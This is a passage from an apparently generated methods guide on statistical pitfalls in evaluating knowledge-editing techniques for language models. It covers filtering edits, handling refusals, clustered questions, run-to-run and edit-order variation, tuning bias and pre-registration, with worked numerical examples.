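| All claims in the prompt | 37.7 | 16.7 | 6.9 | 63.8 |
| Retrieved claims in the prompt | 36.7 | 16.2 | 10.7 | 66.0 |
| MEMIT | 14.8 | 14.2 | 11.7 | 66.8 |
| LoRA | 15.3 | 13.3 | 22.2 | 47.4 |

Putting all the claims in the prompt is the best method for one edit and the worst for 2,048, when most of them no longer fit. LoRA rises from third to first, but it also lowers the LAMBADA score by 21 points. A study that tested only one batch size and no general abilities could have recommended either method, depending on the batch size.

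Most of the other general tests showed little difference between edited and unedited models, probably because GPT-J was too weak for them to show damage. Before any edit, it scored 20.8% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options would score about 20%. LAMBADA and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a text, did show differences between the editors. Before using a benchmark as a control, a researcher should check that the unedited model scores well above chance on it.

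The scoring rule can determine whether editing seems to help. On RippleEdits, with 16 edits per batch, unedited GPT-J scored 54.3% when Pohl and colleagues searched the generated text for answers, higher than any of the four editors. When they scored the answers token by token, the unedited model came last with 35.3%. The unedited model gets some of the questions about unchanged facts right by design, so a method can earn points on a pooled score without changing anything.

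Meng and colleagues combine edit success, generalization and specificity with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. The version of MEND trained on CounterFact scored only 5.5 for specificity on GPT-2 XL. The ordinary average of its three scores is 67.5, well above the unedited model's 41.7, but its harmonic mean is 14.8, below the unedited model's 30.5. The harmonic mean gives a fairer ranking for an editor that changes nearly every neighbour's language, but readers still need the three separate scores to see what went wrong.

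## Which results may be left out, and how should the rest be analysed?

Every score described so far is an average over a set of questions, and researchers rarely include every question they asked. They leave out facts the model could already state before the edit, edits that failed, replies that don't answer the question, and runs that crashed. Whether this is harmless depends mainly on whether the edit could have affected which results were left out.

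### Keeping only the edits that worked

A researcher comparing two editing methods may keep only the questions that the unedited model gets wrong. This filter can't favour either method, because both start from the same unedited model and are tested on the same questions. It does limit the conclusion to facts that the unedited model gets wrong. The researcher also still needs to measure the unedited model again on the kept questions to get a new baseline, because it got some of them wrong by chance.

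Filtering by the edited model's answers is riskier than filtering by the original model's, because each method may then be tested on different cases. Cohen and colleagues did both in RippleEdits, using a test question only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit, and an edit only if the model gave the inserted answer afterwards. If a method succeeds only on easy facts, the second condition limits its score to those facts. The condition does have a rationale, since a claim the model never learned can hardly have consequences for its other answers.

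In a hypothetical test, two methods each attempt the same 100 edits, half to easy facts and half to hard ones. After a successful edit, the model answers a related question correctly 80% of the time for easy facts and 20% for hard ones, whichever method made the edit. After a failed edit, it never answers correctly. Method A succeeds on all 100 edits, while method B succeeds on the 50 easy ones and 10 of the hard ones.

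| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful edits (easy + hard) | 50 + 50 | 50 + 10 |
| Right answers to related questions | 40 + 10 = 50 | 40 + 2 = 42 |
| Score among successful edits | 50/100 = 50% | 42/60 = 70% |
| Score among all edits | 50% | 42% |

B appears to be 20 points better, although it isn't better on any fact. The same filter can also hide a real difference. If A's edits led to right answers 95% of the time for easy facts and 45% for hard ones, both methods would score 70%, and the scores wouldn't show that A is better on both kinds of fact.

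The safest score includes every edit and counts failed edits as failures. A researcher who wants to know what follows from successful edits can compare the methods on the facts that both edited successfully. In the example, 60 facts remain, and both methods score 70% on them.

Cohen and colleagues excluded many edits from their RippleEdits evaluation. On GPT-2, an average of 853 of the 2,000 edits based on recent changes remained across the three weight-editing methods. They left out the prompting results for GPT-2 and GPT-J altogether because they could test at most 20% of the prompting edits. That was sensible, but the results tables don't show how badly prompting did on those models.

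The first condition also causes trouble in comparisons between models, because it filters the test questions separately for each model. For edits about popular subjects, it kept 71% of the questions for GPT-2 and 86% for the larger GPT-NeoX. The finding that ROME handles the consequences of edits better in larger models is therefore based on scores from different sets of questions.

### What to do with refusals

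When Wang and colleagues asked open questions about recent events, they scored only the answers, although the unedited model refused about 50% of the time and the edited model about 20%. Slocum and colleagues did the same. Here is how this scoring might look with 100 questions, where a "match" is an answer that fits the inserted claim.

| | Before the edit | After the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
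| Refusals | 50 | 20 | −30 |
| Matches among answers | 25/50 = 50% | 56/80 = 70% | +20 points |
| Matches among all questions | 25/100 = 25% | 56/100 = 56% | +31 points |
| Matches if every refusal hid a match | 75/100 = 75% | 76/100 = 76% | +1 point |

The 31-point gain is the relevant figure for a developer who wants to know how often users will see the inserted claim. The 20-point gain comes from comparing answers to two different sets of questions, so some of it may be due to which questions the model refused.

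Neither number shows what the score would have been if the model had answered every time. The researcher can bound that score by counting all refusals first as non-matches and then as matches. The score before the edit must lie between 25% and 75%, and the score afterwards between 56% and 76%. These ranges overlap, so the edit may have made the model answer more often without changing which version of events it assigns a higher probability. The change could be anything from a loss of 19 points (56 − 75) to a gain of 51 (76 − 25). The extremes aren't very plausible, but unedited models did tend to favour many of the false news stories, so some of their refusals could well have been matches if they had answered.

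It is better to reduce refusals in the first place, which the researcher can do by giving both models the same date, telling them that the event has already happened, and asking for a best guess. Another option is to compare the models only on the questions that both answered, which would be between 30 and 50 questions here. The table should also report the fall in refusals, since it is a result in its own right.

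Ambiguous replies need the same care. Slocum and colleagues discard them in several of their tests. If 30 replies fit the false claim, 10 fit the true one and 60 are ambiguous, the score is 75%, even though the model clearly adopted the false claim in only 30% of its replies. Cohen and colleagues instead counted a reply such as "unknown" as a failure. Among the 200 failures they examined per method on LLaMA, the model gave no definite answer in 71% after prompting and 45% after ROME edits. Leaving these replies out would have removed a larger share of the failures for prompting than for ROME.

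### Crashed runs

If an edit damages a model so badly that it produces no usable text, discarding the run as a technical fault removes the worst damage from the results. Real technical faults also happen, and it isn't always clear whether the edit or a fault caused a run to fail.

*Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) compared a model before and after an edit in 1,533 pairs of trials. Some hit infrastructure errors and needed a rerun, so the paper reports results with and without the reruns. Successes rose from 1,356 to 1,376 when the reruns replaced the errors, and from 1,342 to 1,360 when the errors were left in.

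Because the trials come in pairs, a simple test can show whether chance could explain the gain. The test uses only the pairs in which the outcome changed. If the edit had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to improve or get worse. With the reruns, 25 pairs improved and 5 got worse, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.03% of the time. With the errors left in, the split was 34 to 16, and the corresponding probability is about 1.5%. The net gain is similar, 20 successes with the reruns and 18 with the errors left in, but the errors add noise and weaken the evidence.

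Even 1.5% is probably too low, because the coin-toss calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. The 1,533 pairs covered only 577 variants of the task, tested with three random seeds, and an edit that helps with a variant under one seed will often help with it under another. The edited model also had two fewer successes overall under one of the seeds.

### Fifty questions about one fact

Editing studies often make the same mistake with facts. A study that inserts ten claims and asks 50 questions about each has 500 answers, but if the model takes in one claim and rejects another, all 50 answers about each will tend to go the same way. The within-fact correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if answers about the same fact are no more alike than answers about different facts, and 1 if they are identical. With *m* questions per fact,

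design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so 500 answers are worth about 32.

| Facts | Questions per fact | Answers | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 15.7 | 32 |
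| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 150.7 | 33 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 3.7 | 135 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1 | 500 |

If a model scores 60% on 500 questions about ten facts, the usual formula for independent answers gives a 95% interval of about 4 points either side, but the correct interval is about 17. Writing ten times as many questions about the same ten facts adds almost no information, while spreading the original 500 over 50 facts more than quadruples the information.

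*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Anthropic's guidance on statistics for model evaluations, shows that allowing for related questions matters on real tests. MGSM contains the same maths questions in several languages, much as editing studies reword questions about a fact. Allowing for the relation between them raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

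### Three ways to analyse by fact

The simplest remedy is to subtract the baseline score for each question, average the changes within each fact, and treat those averages as the data. Suppose the gains for the ten facts are 60, 55, 50, 45, 40, 10, 5, 5, 0 and −10 points. The mean is 26 and the standard error is 8.3, so a paired *t*-test gives a 95% interval from about 7 to 45 points. The edit apparently works on average, but ten facts are too few to tell whether the average gain is small or large.

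*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula that does much the same directly from the questions. If *dᵢ꜀* is the change on question *i* about fact *c*, *d̄* is the average change and *n* is the number of questions, then

standard error = (1/*n*) √( Σ꜀ ( Σᵢ (*dᵢ꜀* − *d̄*) )² ).

The inner sum adds the deviations for one fact before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other. Here the formula gives 7.9 points, slightly below 8.3, because it works best with many facts. The guidance also recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

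A second remedy is to resample by fact. The researcher draws ten facts at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and computes the average gain over all the questions about the drawn facts. This is repeated thousands of times, and the middle 95% of these averages is the interval. Drawing individual questions instead would break up the groups and make the interval far too narrow.

Resampling can't make up for a shortage of facts, because it never draws a fact that the study didn't include. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in a store of information that an AI agent writes for itself, shows how a small sample can mislead. In one experiment, each random seed set a different topic. After three seeds, differences between topics seemed to account for 2% of the variation, but after six more, they accounted for 69%.

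The third remedy is a statistical model with a random effect for each fact:

score = average + effect of the condition + level of the fact + noise.

This kind of model suits studies with several editing methods and control conditions. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that it reproduces the paired and grouped formulas when there are only two conditions, and extends them to any number. More conditions mean more comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance, so the paper also recommends correcting for multiple comparisons.

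Anand's study of how edited models treat documents had 58,464 observations but only 174 facts, so Anand analysed it with a random effect for each fact. This allows facts to have different baselines but assumes that an editing method shifts every fact by the same amount. Edits usually affect some facts much more than others, and standard errors will be too small if the analysis ignores this. The statistical model should therefore also let the method's effect vary by fact. Anand's other intervals come from resampling by fact, which doesn't assume that the effect is the same for every fact.

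### Another run, another order

All of these intervals describe one edited model. If the researcher trained it again, the new copy might score differently on the same questions.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured how much results varied between ordinary fine-tuning runs that differed only in the seed, which sets the starting values of the LoRA weights and the order of the training data. On a test of 1,000 questions, the choice of questions gave an uncertainty of ±3.4 points. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large, and adding questions would not have reduced it.

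An editing study should therefore repeat the whole procedure several times, for the control conditions as well as the edit. In synthetic document finetuning, the generated documents also vary by chance, so a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about the method, and not just one set of documents, should generate a new set for each run.

MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute each weight change with a formula, so, as Anand points out, they return the same result for every seed unless the edits arrive in a different order. Changing only the seed is therefore not enough to measure variation between runs, even though identical scores from five seeds would make a study seem perfectly reproducible.

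The order of edits can greatly affect the results. *LEMoE* (2024) reported that shuffling the same edits changed one method's results by more than 20 points. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) rearranged CounterFact edits by estimated difficulty. AlphaEdit's overall score was 81.76 and 82.77 in two of the orders but 54.70 in a third, so a test of only one of the first two would have made the method look stable.

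One cause is interference between edits to the same subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) repeated each of its experiments 30 times on different examples and found that the first edit in a sequence scored much lower when the last edit was about the same subject than when it was about a different one. A dataset may therefore give an unrepresentative result if it happens to put such edits close together or far apart.

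Small differences between methods are especially suspect. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen editing methods on CounterFact and prints the best score in each column in bold. On Llama-3, FisherEdit has an edit success of 99.90% and AlphaEdit 99.79%. The edit-success figures in the table are all consistent with a test of 975 edits. If that was the test size, FisherEdit is ahead by one edit on Llama-3, and AlphaEdit is ahead by one edit on each of the other two models. FisherEdit's larger lead in generalization on Qwen2.5, 71.08 against 64.15, is more interesting.

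Those scores come from single runs in the dataset's own order, but an appendix adds three shuffled orders, the same three for every method. That is a good design. The appendix compares the methods with Welch's test, which treats the two sets of runs as unrelated. Subtracting the scores order by order would make better use of the pairing, although three orders are few for any test. (Anand also ran at most three, and declined to report an average for Mistral because the effect varied threefold.)

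### Choosing settings on other facts

Trying many versions of a method and reporting only the best one exaggerates how well the method works. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher tests each on 100 questions. Their scores will typically differ from 50% by about 5 points, and the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, though it would average only 50% on new questions.

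To avoid this, the researcher can choose the settings on one set of facts and report results on another. Splitting the questions about each fact isn't enough, because a prompt that happens to suit the claim about baking cakes will do well on both halves of the cake questions.

Slocum and colleagues used the best variation they found of each of the three methods, including the best of 20 persuasive prompts. If they chose the variations using the same 24 claims they report results on, the scores are probably somewhat too high. This is unlikely to explain why prompting did worse under challenge, because prompting benefited from the selection too.

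Each method should also get the same amount of tuning. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, add a penalty to MEMIT that confines each edit to fewer dimensions of the model's internal state. They set its strength by hand for each model, and in one case for each dataset, while the rival methods kept the settings from their official code or from EasyEdit. They also report results for three strengths on each of four combinations of model and dataset. All three beat plain MEMIT in every combination on exact-match edit success and on leaving control answers unchanged, so the conclusion that the penalty helps doesn't depend on their choice of strength, but the size of the benefit does. On GPT-2 XL with CounterFact, plain MEMIT scored 43.3% for exact-match generalization, and the three strengths scored 60.0%, 53.7% and 46.3%.

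### Deciding before seeing the results

Chen and colleagues give no error bars, and explain in their checklist that these aren't standard in editing benchmarks. Nobody seems to have counted how many editing papers report uncertainty, but audits of related work aren't encouraging. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined developers' model cards for fine-tuned models and found that only three, or 1.5%, reported results from more than one training run. According to two cards, the released model was the best of three seeds. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of another area of AI research, found that 12 of 27 papers gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. In at least seven, the design, the measure or a threshold changed after an evaluation.

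Researchers can prevent much of this by setting their rules in writing before the first edit. The rules should specify the test facts and questions, the filter on the unedited model, the main measure, the number of runs, and how to handle refusals, ambiguous replies and crashes. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of personalised writing, allowed no changes to its data, scoring rubric, exclusion rules or analysis once the researchers had learned which outputs came from which condition. If researchers later find a good reason to exclude something, such as a question with two right answers, they can report the result with and without it.

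*Aegix Pulse* also used Holm's method to correct for testing four hypotheses. This method multiplies the smallest of the four *p*-values by 4, the next by 3, and so on. A *p*-value of 0.015, which looks convincing alone, becomes 0.06 if it is the smallest of the four.

Claims that an edit left other facts unchanged need a different rule, because a study with too few control facts will almost never find a significant change. Suppose accuracy on control facts falls by 1 point, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 2. The change isn't significant, but a loss of 4 points would matter to many developers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests for such claims, with bounds fixed in advance. If the researchers in this example had set the largest acceptable loss at 3 points, they would not have shown that the edit was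 safe, because the interval includes larger losses. They would need to test more control facts to find out.
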